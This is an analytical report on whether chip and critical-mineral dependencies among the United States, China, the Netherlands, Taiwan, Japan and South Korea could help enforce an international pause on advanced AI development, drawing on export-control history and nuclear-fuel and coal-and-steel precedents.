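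A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. People close to another Chinese prototype gave Reuters an earlier date, 2030. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. If so, outsiders may overestimate China's progress, and a supplier that believed the announcements could give up its leverage too early.

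Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and they are less powerful. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

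In the same forecast, Huawei falls further behind in processors. Nvidia now gets nearly 3 times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei does, and would get 9 times as much in 2028. If Huawei then smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of HBM, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but only about a ninth of the compute. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's main remedy, stacking circuits vertically, to reach an Ascend chip until 2030.

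Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, rising to 141,000 by early 2028.

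A country far behind the leader could still break a pause. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of training runs, Horinger could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a year and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in less than four days, using only Huawei's chips. Cutting off China's supply of Nvidia chips would not prevent either run, but it would limit how many such sites China could build, and so how quickly an open breakout could overtake a rival that had restarted.

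### What the United States and its partners have built

The United States has moved in the same direction, with more success in chips than in minerals. TSMC's first Arizona factory produces four-nanometre chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. Common estimates put the factory's full capacity at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, about 2% of TSMC's worldwide capacity. Intel has also started making chips in Arizona with its most advanced process. The US government could therefore count on some leading-edge production if Taiwan's stopped, but much less than American AI companies now use.

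The dates in this table are the companies' own targets from 2025 and early 2026, and such projects often run late.

| Project | Output reached | Next stage planned |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | Four-nanometre chips since the end of 2024 | Three-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027; more advanced ones by about 2030 |
| MP Materials, California and Texas | 721 tonnes of the main magnet rare earths in the third quarter of 2025 | Capacity for 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, with a new plant due in 2028 |
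| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, since May 2025 | Larger heavy rare-earth plant |
| Alcoa and partners, Western Australia | None at the time of the plan | Up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year, from late 2026 |
| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | None at the time of the plan | Smelter for several metals, including gallium and germanium, from 2029 |

Gallium is a much easier chokepoint to escape than magnets. The US Geological Survey estimated that the world produced about 760 tonnes of raw gallium in 2024, while American factories used about 19 tonnes. The Australian plant alone could supply several times that amount, although the United States also imports gallium inside finished parts. The world makes more than 200,000 tonnes of magnets a year, so 10,000 tonnes would be less than 5% of the total.

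Low prices have been as much of an obstacle to new mines and refineries as geology. Chinese producers can undercut a new mine or refinery until it closes, so private investors hesitate to build one. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price. This resembles China's willingness to pay for inefficient chips, since both governments are paying more than ordinary customers would in order to secure their supply.

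The United States has also tried to organise its partners. In December 2025, six weeks after the Busan truce, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition for AI supply chains from minerals to data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose machines and factories matter most, take part but have not signed.

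The Atlantic Council thinks Pax Silica's members still depend on countries outside the coalition for minerals, and that Australia and India together can't supply enough. It recommends a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ores. The coalition could in principle help enforce a pause, since its members control much of the chip supply chain. But the State Department designed it to compete with China, and some members joined for investment or better access to American AI products.

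### What the controls added

China's recent progress can't all be credited to the controls, because China wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before them. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. A year later, the "Made in China 2025" plan and its supporting documents set targets for domestic production of 40% of the chips China used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the share at only about 17% in 2021, and foreign-owned factories in China made much of that. SMIC was also selling seven-nanometre chips in 2022, before the October rules.

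American pressure also began before 2022. In 2018 a ban on American parts nearly destroyed the telecoms company ZTE, and in 2019 the US blacklisted Huawei. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times account of how Huawei became central to China's AI effort after Trump tried to cripple the company in his first term. A strict comparison of China with and without controls, which nobody can run, would therefore have to start before 2018.

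The broad controls of 2022 probably did the most to change what Chinese chipmakers would buy. Before then, SMIC had good reason to choose a better American or Dutch tool over a Chinese one, so Chinese toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls made foreign tools a much worse purchase because their spare parts might be cut off. Beijing then added money through a third chip fund, launched in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Aishengna dates from August 2023, the year after the controls.

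A mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review argues that the controls have done harm and mostly failed. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek still produced advanced models, while the restrictions disrupted Western chip companies and China retaliated with mineral controls. The essay also argues that the policy has blocked progress on international AI safety, since no set of rules can work without China. It predates the AI dialogue that the two governments opened in September 2026, while the chip controls were still in force. The controls therefore did not prevent talks, but they may have made substantial results harder to reach.

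The opposing view is that the controls still constrain China's chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. The American Enterprise Institute, which wants tighter controls, estimates that China has only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think the controls make it unlikely to catch up.

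China's progress on different tools supports this second view, at least for the hardest technologies. China remains furthest behind in EUV, where foreigners have refused most firmly. The Netherlands has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China since 2019. Chinese companies have done better in etching and deposition, where the engineering is easier. If China had mainly lacked motivation, it should have advanced furthest in EUV.

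Both views can be right about different years. In an invented example, China makes one unit of AI chips a year and imports four. Without controls, imports stay at four units a year and domestic output grows by 40% a year. With controls, imports stop but domestic growth rises to 60%. China then gets fewer new chips each year than it would have without controls for about four and a half years, and more after that. If imports would have grown by 10% a year, the shortfall lasts nearly five and a half years. The real shortfall may last much longer, since Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would still reduce China's compute in 2030 even if its chipmaking grows quickly.

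The timing of the controls' effects matters more for a pause than which side of the debate is right. If the controls constrain China now but speed up its chip production later, they make an early pause easier to enforce and a late one harder.

### The two-month extensions

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to a two-month extension of their trade truce, which was up for renewal in November. Beijing welcomed the extra time, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the other measures China kept suspended, including a 24% tariff, port fees, and restrictions on 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another. A 10% tariff stayed in force.

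The truce was tested a week later, on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get those licences. Ganglani notes that Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction". It had reacted to earlier American rules by restricting minerals, sometimes within a day.

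This time China held back. On 24 November, eight days after the American rule, its commerce ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales until 27 January. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the suspended clause also covers industrial superhard materials and stricter checks on graphite. The American rule may have been too narrow to justify breaking the truce, or Beijing may have been saving its response for the talks in December and January.

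Washington had also held back. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Didi Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the Singapore firm Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This is unusually direct evidence that fear of retaliation restrained an American chip control. Such fear can prevent escalation, but it could also weaken a pause by keeping a government from acting against a suspected violator.

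Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America, in a report carried by Alaska Native News, that the extension suspended China's restrictions aimed at the United States but did not end its export control system. General licences and the ban on military uses remained. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi called the extension a sign of goodwill and said clear signals let companies anticipate changes in supply.

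The day after China's announcement, the US government said it planned a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. American officials had been looking to replace tariffs that courts had struck down, and China had warned on 9 November that it would adjust its own measures in response. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the main question was what conditions would let the truce continue beyond January.

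Mutual chokepoints have so far kept both governments from returning to the measures of October 2025. This restraint has lasted more than a year, even though the two countries distrust each other and have no inspectors or treaty. Supply chains were not the only reason, since Trump also wanted successful summits and American farmers wanted Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump gained little from three meetings with Xi during the year.

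A promise that expires in two months is a weak basis for a pause lasting years. A five-year pause would need 30 such renewals. If each independently had a 95% chance of success, all 30 would succeed only about 21% of the time, compared with 77% for five annual renewals with the same odds. Neither government has used the truce to become more dependent on the other. Since Busan, Washington has launched Pax Silica and paid for new refineries, while Beijing has discouraged imports of American chips and begun producing its own DUV machines.

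The United States and China are unlikely to escape each other's controls at the same speed. If the planned refineries open on time, the United States could stop depending on China for gallium by about 2029, though magnets will take longer. China may not have a working substitute for EUV machines until well into the 2030s. China would then lose part of its ability to retaliate while the United States kept much of its own. A truce that depends on each side's ability to hurt the other would be less secure in those years, and China would have a reason to use its mineral controls before they weakened.

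## Whether supplier states would enforce a pause

The United States relies on other countries for much of its power over China's chip supply. The most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands, most leading processors from Taiwan and most AI memory from South Korea. To punish China for breaking a pause, these governments would have to give up sales and risk retaliation. They would also have to punish the United States, which protects them, if it broke the pause.

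### What each supplier could refuse

| Supplier | What it could refuse | What it would risk by refusing China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | About a fifth of ASML's sales; Chinese minerals |
| Taiwan | Advanced processors and packaging | Sales of ordinary chips; military pressure from Beijing |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals, coating machines and older lithography machines | A large share of Tokyo Electron's sales; Chinese rare earths |
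| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory factories in China |

Japan makes few advanced chips, but its companies make around 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating chipmakers use to print circuits, and Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that apply it. South Korea is in an awkward position because Beijing could obstruct Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large part of their ordinary memory chips in China.

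All four governments have their own export laws, and some have used them without American prompting. In July 2019, Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. The two countries were quarrelling over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the Second World War. South Korean factories used their stockpiles and found other suppliers, Japanese exporters lost business, and Japan lifted the requirement in March 2023. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended them two days later when South Africa asked for talks.

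Neither South Korea nor South Africa could do the supplier much harm in return. No supplier acting alone seems to have tried anything similar against the United States or China.

### How Washington obtained the Dutch limits

The United States began lobbying the Dutch government in 2018, possibly after ASML received its first Chinese order for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, as van Gerven reported in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*. Washington had no legal means of stopping the sale, so the decision belonged to the Dutch. American rules applied to foreign equipment only if American components made up more than 25% of its content, and ASML's machine fell below that, according to eeNews Europe. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on goods with military uses, isn't binding.

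The American campaign relied on persuasion. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes lobbying by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and a classified intelligence report that White House officials shared with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in July 2019. ASML's export licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

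Controls on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines took longer. In October 2022, the United States restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt similar controls. President Biden raised the subject with Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. In June, the Netherlands began requiring licences for immersion DUV machines that could align one circuit pattern over another to within 1.5 nanometres, which covered ASML's three most advanced models.

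ASML kept shipping DUV machines to China after the January 2023 export-control deal. Dutch licences issued that September allowed deliveries until January 2024, and ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. The Dutch revoked licences for two of the models in January 2024, a year after the deal, following American complaints. In Gan's main example, a follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, so a violator that stocked up during a delay of that length might win before supplies stopped.

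In October 2023, the United States lowered the threshold for American content from 25% to zero for somewhat older immersion machines going to advanced factories, so any American content brought a Dutch machine under American law. The Netherlands adopted matching limits in September 2024. According to ASML's *Announcement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences for these machines. The Dutch had regained control of the licensing by accepting a policy Washington had already imposed. They also took some of the blame, since China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" with them while accusing the United States of coercion, according to the South China Morning Post.

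### How much leverage ASML gives the Dutch

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* concludes from interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about the DUV negotiations that ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage by itself. The Netherlands is a strong test case because it should be the small country most able to use its place in the chip supply chain to bargain with a great power.

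Some evidence points the other way. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, and Alan Estevez, who ran its export controls, called this a "down payment" towards allied cooperation. The Dutch also had months before their rules took effect. But Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that Washington would not have restricted American tools unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking.

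The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. In the interviews, one official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Officials held back mainly because Biden wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. Some also worried that foreign companies would stop using American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had pushed harder.

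ASML's American ties explain their confidence. The company gets its EUV light source from San Diego, does much of its research in Connecticut, and builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The Dutch could seriously hurt American chipmaking by withholding EUV machines, but Washington could then stop ASML from building any. It could also retaliate through finance or defence.

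Former officials may prefer not to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch also never threatened to start a cut-off, so the negotiations tested only whether they could resist joining one. Still, the interviews fit the outcome, since the Netherlands gave way on both EUV and DUV machines.

Dylan sets three conditions for a middle power to have real leverage. It must control something the leading powers cannot easily replace, a cutoff must hurt them more than it hurts the middle power, and the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition because of ASML. Against the United States, it probably fails at least the third, as do Taiwan, which needs American arms, and Japan and South Korea, which host American troops. All four are in a better position against China, provided Washington backs them. Suppliers could therefore help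 punish China for breaking a pause, but they probably wouldn't punish the United States.

### The MATCH Act

The Biden administration's restraint has not lasted. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who then ran export controls at the Commerce Department, complained that allies were undermining American rules by "backfilling", or selling what American companies could not. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Kessler threatened to act alone if allies did not comply.

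In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to the Senate sponsors cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

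The bill would also end the servicing of advanced machines already in China. Washington was already pressing the Dutch to do this in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Under the bill, ASML could no longer supply spare parts or software updates for them.

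Chinese sales are still important to ASML, though less so than they were. China accounted for 33% of its revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). That would be about €9 billion of the €44–45 billion in total sales expected this year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an interest in saying so, but some independent analysts see a similar danger. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu 2026) reports that they consider American intervention the main threat to the company's dominance.

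A ban on servicing could also backfire by leaving Chinese engineers free to take the machines apart and copy them. Some participants raised this concern at a meeting of industry leaders and policy experts described in CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026). ASML's engineers may currently deter copying, because it would put their service visits at risk. A ban would also stop them from seeing how the machines are used, which inspectors would want to know during a pause.

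The timing of a servicing ban matters most for a pause. If Congress imposes this fast-acting penalty now, for reasons unrelated to a pause, nobody can later threaten it as punishment for a breakout. The United States could offer to lift the ban in return for Chinese compliance, but Beijing would have to trust that offer, and Chinese engineers would have had time to find substitutes.

ASML could also be unable to obey one country's laws without breaking another's. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A treaty that China had signed would give ASML a better legal defence than an American statute, but if China had just broken the treaty, it might ignore that defence.

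The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby lawmakers against it, a step he called "exceptional" in The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). In November, the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The dispute is about who decides on the restrictions, since the Netherlands already restricts many of the same machines.

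Parts of the bill are more conciliatory. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress says a diplomatic agreement, including positive incentives, is the most sustainable way to align controls. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have American agencies consult allies when deciding which tools and factories to cover.

The bill's supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass this year. But Senator Ruben Gallego said the attached bill was too broad and needed changes first, so it could be delayed until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

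### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan's chip industry may protect it from attack, which complicates any plan to use that industry to enforce a pause. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack a supplier it depends on, and that the United States would defend one it cannot replace. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) emphasises Washington's strong interest in the security of an island that makes most of America's AI chips.

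Taiwan's "silicon shield" deters China less now that American controls have cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's best AI chips. China still buys many ordinary Taiwanese chips, but the United States would lose more if the most advanced factories were destroyed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats American dependence on Taiwan as a serious vulnerability because a Chinese invasion could cut off the supply of AI chips, and it recommends building chip factories in the United States.

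Taiwan's chip factories could also make it a target, though they are unlikely to be Beijing's main motive, since it claimed the island decades before TSMC existed. An invader would struggle to run the factories without foreign help, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the EUV machines remotely. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan to destroy the factories if China invaded, so that Beijing could not expect to capture them.

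A war over Taiwan would stop its chip supplies to everyone, whoever won. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of annual output. That gives all sides a reason for restraint, but the war would not affect their positions in an AI race equally. If TSMC's factories closed while SMIC's kept running, American compute would grow much more slowly and China's would begin to catch up. In Gan's model, a smaller gap in compute shortens the response window, so a war could make a pause harder to maintain even if neither side restarted AI development at first.

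Supplies could also fail without a war over Taiwan. Chip factories need helium, and the Stimson Center notes that Qatar, which produces 34% of the world's helium, had to halt production because of the war in Iran. Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan had already fallen to zero between 2022 and 2024. A country that lost chips because of such a shortage might suspect a deliberate cut-off, so the problem of false alarms applies to trade as well as AI development.

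Moving production abroad weakens the American side of the shield, because Washington would lose less if Taiwan fell. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, and Taiwanese companies have promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The Stimson Center says the pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, but argues that closer business ties could still strengthen the shield. That is plausible for the next few years, since only one of TSMC's six planned factories in Arizona was operating in early 2026, but it will be less plausible once the others open.

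If a pause cut demand for AI chips, it would also weaken the shield, because Taiwan's factories would matter less to Washington, though phones and ordinary computers would still depend on them. But CEPA's participants also heard the suggestion that slowing China's AI development could deter an attack by giving Taiwan, Japan and Australia time to build up their defence industries. A mutual pause would give them some of that time, but China's armed forces could use the same years to prepare.

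Using Taiwan to enforce a pause could make a blockade more likely. If the main penalty for a Chinese breakout were the loss of Taiwanese supplies, Beijing would already have factored in that loss when it decided to break out, and would then have less reason to avoid a blockade. Taiwan therefore seems better suited to counting chips than to punishing violators.

### What a pause would cost the suppliers

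A pause itself might cost suppliers more than enforcing it would. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, but now says this won't fully meet demand, which AI is driving (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030 (trend.at 2026, *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal*).

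Two increases of 30% would leave capacity 69% above its present level. If sales grew in proportion, ASML would earn about €30 billion a year more than it does now, over three times what it earns in China. This is a generous estimate of what a pause could cost ASML, because income from servicing would grow more slowly and some of the new machines would make chips for other uses. But preventing even a third of that growth would cost ASML more than losing its Chinese customers.

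Other suppliers may be more exposed to a pause. TSMC said AI processors made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025 and expected their sales to grow quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up over 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue at the end of 2024, and chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025.

How much suppliers would lose depends on what the pause restricts. If companies could keep buying chips to run existing models, suppliers would lose some growth but keep most of their business. They would lose far more if governments closed the factories that make AI chips. Closing the factories would also do the most to keep the response window from shrinking, so suppliers have the most reason to oppose the version of a pause that is easiest to maintain.

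Lower demand would also make customers who violate the pause more attractive to suppliers. ASML can replace a lost Chinese order with one from elsewhere during a boom, but a company with idle factories during a pause might find a violator's order hard to refuse. ASML's shipments in late 2023 suggest that a supplier will sell quickly while its licences still allow it.

Governments may weigh this differently from companies. None of the four supplier states is close to building superintelligence, so each could expect to lose influence if the United States or China built it. A government that took the risk seriously might accept a large loss for ASML or SK Hynix. So far, the Dutch government has mostly defended its right to decide and ASML's access to China, and neither is enough to predict what it would do about a pause.

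### One supplier or several

Having several suppliers can make a cut-off more reliable if they sell different essential inputs, or less reliable if they sell the same one. Advanced AI chips need lithography machines, photoresist and HBM, so a violator that lost any one of them would struggle to make the chips even if the other suppliers kept selling. Where suppliers sell substitutes, one that keeps selling is enough to undo the penalty. A ban on Korean HBM would achieve little if the American company Micron filled the orders.

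Suppose suppliers decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of cutting off a violator and a 5% chance of wrongly cutting off a compliant state. As before, the threat deters more as *p* − *q* grows, where *p* is the chance that a violator loses its supply and *q* is the chance that a compliant state does.

| Suppliers | *p* | *q* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
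| Four, each selling a different essential input | 99.8% | 18.5% | 81 points |
| Four, all selling the same input | 41% | almost 0% | 41 points |

Four suppliers of different inputs deter slightly better than one in this example, but they make a compliant state nearly four times as likely to lose something essential. If each supplier's chance of wrongly cutting off a compliant state rises above about 8%, a single supplier deters better. Japan's dispute with South Korea suggests such cut-offs are a real risk. When four suppliers sell the same input, a compliant state almost never loses access to it, because all four would have to refuse at once, but a violator can usually find one willing to sell.

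Suppliers would also have to judge accusations that they could not check. In 2026, ASML denied selling an EUV machine to China, and DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that nobody had published evidence that one was there. Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but declined to provide evidence. According to IO+, the company pointed out that the machines weigh 180 tonnes, which would make one hard to move secretly. If Washington accused China of obtaining such a machine during a pause, a cautious supplier might wait for proof. Waiting would protect China from a false accusation, but would give it more time if the accusation were true.

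The suppliers would not decide independently, because American law applies to most of their products and American forces protect their territory. They tend to join American cut-offs after some delay, but they have little reason to bear the cost of a ban alone when Washington prefers to sell, as it did with Nvidia's H200. Having several suppliers therefore does little to protect China if the United States abuses the supply chain or breaks the pause.

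## Treaty terms that could keep dependence from breaking a pause

Supplier governments would probably follow Washington on whom to cut off, so a state considering joining a pause would want the agreement to specify when suppliers may stop selling. Dependence leaves trade records showing who has bought what, and it means a state that cheats can expect losses. Negotiators would try to keep both effects. They would try to remove the fear of being cut off that dependence also creates among compliant states, and the chance to use the pause to build a rival industry. Governments have tried something similar with nuclear fuel, and with coal and steel.

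### Nuclear fuel after India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India said that the explosion was peaceful and so did not break its promise. The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response to the explosion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010). The group's first members, who included the Soviet Union, met in London from 1975 and drew up a list of equipment that they would export only under international inspection.

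The group also urged restraint in selling enrichment plants, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material from uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. This had some success. The Strategist's *Is nuclear proliferation back?* reports that France and Germany suspended their exports of controversial plants soon after the suppliers agreed on their guidelines in 1977.

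Withholding fuel worked less well. India's Tarapur power station ran on American uranium under an agreement that lasted until 1993. According to a statement to the Parliament of India (1981), the United States had agreed to supply the fuel throughout, and India had agreed to use no other enriched uranium there. Deliveries began to be delayed in 1975. According to an earlier statement to the Parliament of India (1978), one delay was due to a non-proliferation bill then before the US Congress, although President Carter had promised in January that the fuel would come.

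The bill became law in March 1978. It made fuel exports conditional on inspection of all a buyer's peaceful nuclear sites, and it applied to existing agreements as well as new ones. Carter hoped India would accept these terms, but Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, judges that Carter's visit there achieved little of substance. American deliveries stopped within a few years and France took over as supplier. By then India was doing more of the processing itself, making fuel rods from French uranium gas where it had once bought finished rods from the United States (Business India, 1993). France in turn declined to continue supplying India after October 1993 unless it opened all its sites to inspection.

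India still had not accepted those inspections when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In March 2006 it agreed to permanent inspection of its civilian plants, provided that each had an assured supply of fuel for as long as it ran. Outlook India's *The Heart of the Matter* attributes that condition to "bitter memories of Tarapur". A supply guarantee therefore helped to secure inspections that the cut-off had not, but India kept its weapons and its military sites stayed closed to inspectors.

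Other importers suffered for what India had done. Canada demanded new conditions from all its customers, and in 1977 it withheld uranium from Japan and the European Community until they renegotiated. The embargo caused no blackouts, and Neff and Jacoby (1979) estimated in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* that most major nuclear countries could run for three to six years without new uranium, because fuel takes so long to process and utilities held large stocks. But the episode damaged confidence in the suppliers. Even in 1975, when American regulators had only begun to examine export licences more closely, a West German minister said the closer scrutiny showed the need to become as independent as possible.

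Importers set out to enrich their own uranium years before the American law passed, so the law did not prompt them. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, and the French-led consortium Eurodif followed in 1972. Their members disliked depending on an American monopoly and wanted to compete with the United States in selling reactors. In 1973 the United States began requiring customers to commit eight years ahead, and in 1974 it stopped taking orders, which gave both groups more reason to continue. By 1979 Neff and Jacoby thought that using fuel as leverage was "at least problematic and perhaps self-defeating". Congress had also known that strict American controls might send buyers to less careful suppliers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*.

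Direct pressure to stop nuclear fuel-making projects had mixed results. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, but West Germany and Brazil both reacted badly when the Carter administration asked them to suspend a deal that included enrichment technology, as the Wilson Center recounts. Brazil announced in 1987 that it had learned to enrich uranium by itself. Cleary reviews several such cases in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* and calls optimism about America's power to dissuade other countries "misplaced".

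The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a fuel bank meant to make such plants less necessary. The American law of 1978 called for an international fuel authority, but the IAEA's board did not approve the bank until 2010, and the first uranium reached its store in Kazakhstan in 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes, enough for one large reactor. A country can buy from it if politics interrupts its normal supply and it has complied with inspections. The agency's head decides whether a country meets these criteria, so no supplier government has to agree at the time. By 2025 no country had used the bank, which might mean that it reassures buyers or that the ordinary market already did. Arms Control Wonk's *Fuel Assurance* (2008) suggests that how much a state trusts its supply depends mainly on its wider relations with the suppliers. If so, a chip guarantee would reassure South Korea,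 which has little need for one, much more than it would reassure China.

### The Coal and Steel Community

France and West Germany went further than a guarantee. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing both countries' coal and steel under a common authority, so that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952, seven years after the Second World War ended.

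Its High Authority had powers that an AI treaty might copy. Members could not put tariffs or export limits on coal and steel sold to one another. Companies had to declare large investments, which made it hard to expand an arms industry unnoticed, and the Authority could fine those that broke the rules. It could share out supplies in a shortage and set production quotas in a glut, but the quotas needed the governments' consent. The governments refused its request for coal quotas in 1959, when unsold stocks were piling up, but agreed to steel quotas in 1980.

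The community took away the fear of a cut-off and made rearmament visible, and its members never fought one another. It is hard to say how much credit it deserves, because so much else held them together. The United States stationed troops in West Germany, which had no army until 1955. France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union, and Washington, which was paying for much of Europe's recovery, wanted them to cooperate. Even then, the French parliament rejected a plan for a common army in 1954. The United States and China have no common protector, and they have no shared enemy unless their leaders come to see uncontrolled AI as one.

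One of the conditions does apply to an AI treaty. The Allies already limited West German steel output and supervised the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted shared control partly because it would replace controls that bound Germany alone. China is in a similar position with American chip controls. A treaty that replaced those controls with limits on both countries would offer Beijing more than one that kept them and added new limits.

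### A guaranteed supply of ordinary chips

The most obvious term to borrow is a promise that compliant members can keep buying chips to run existing models. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders, which makes access to chips a reason to join. The guarantee is weak, though, because a presumption that officials will approve a sale does not oblige anyone to make it.

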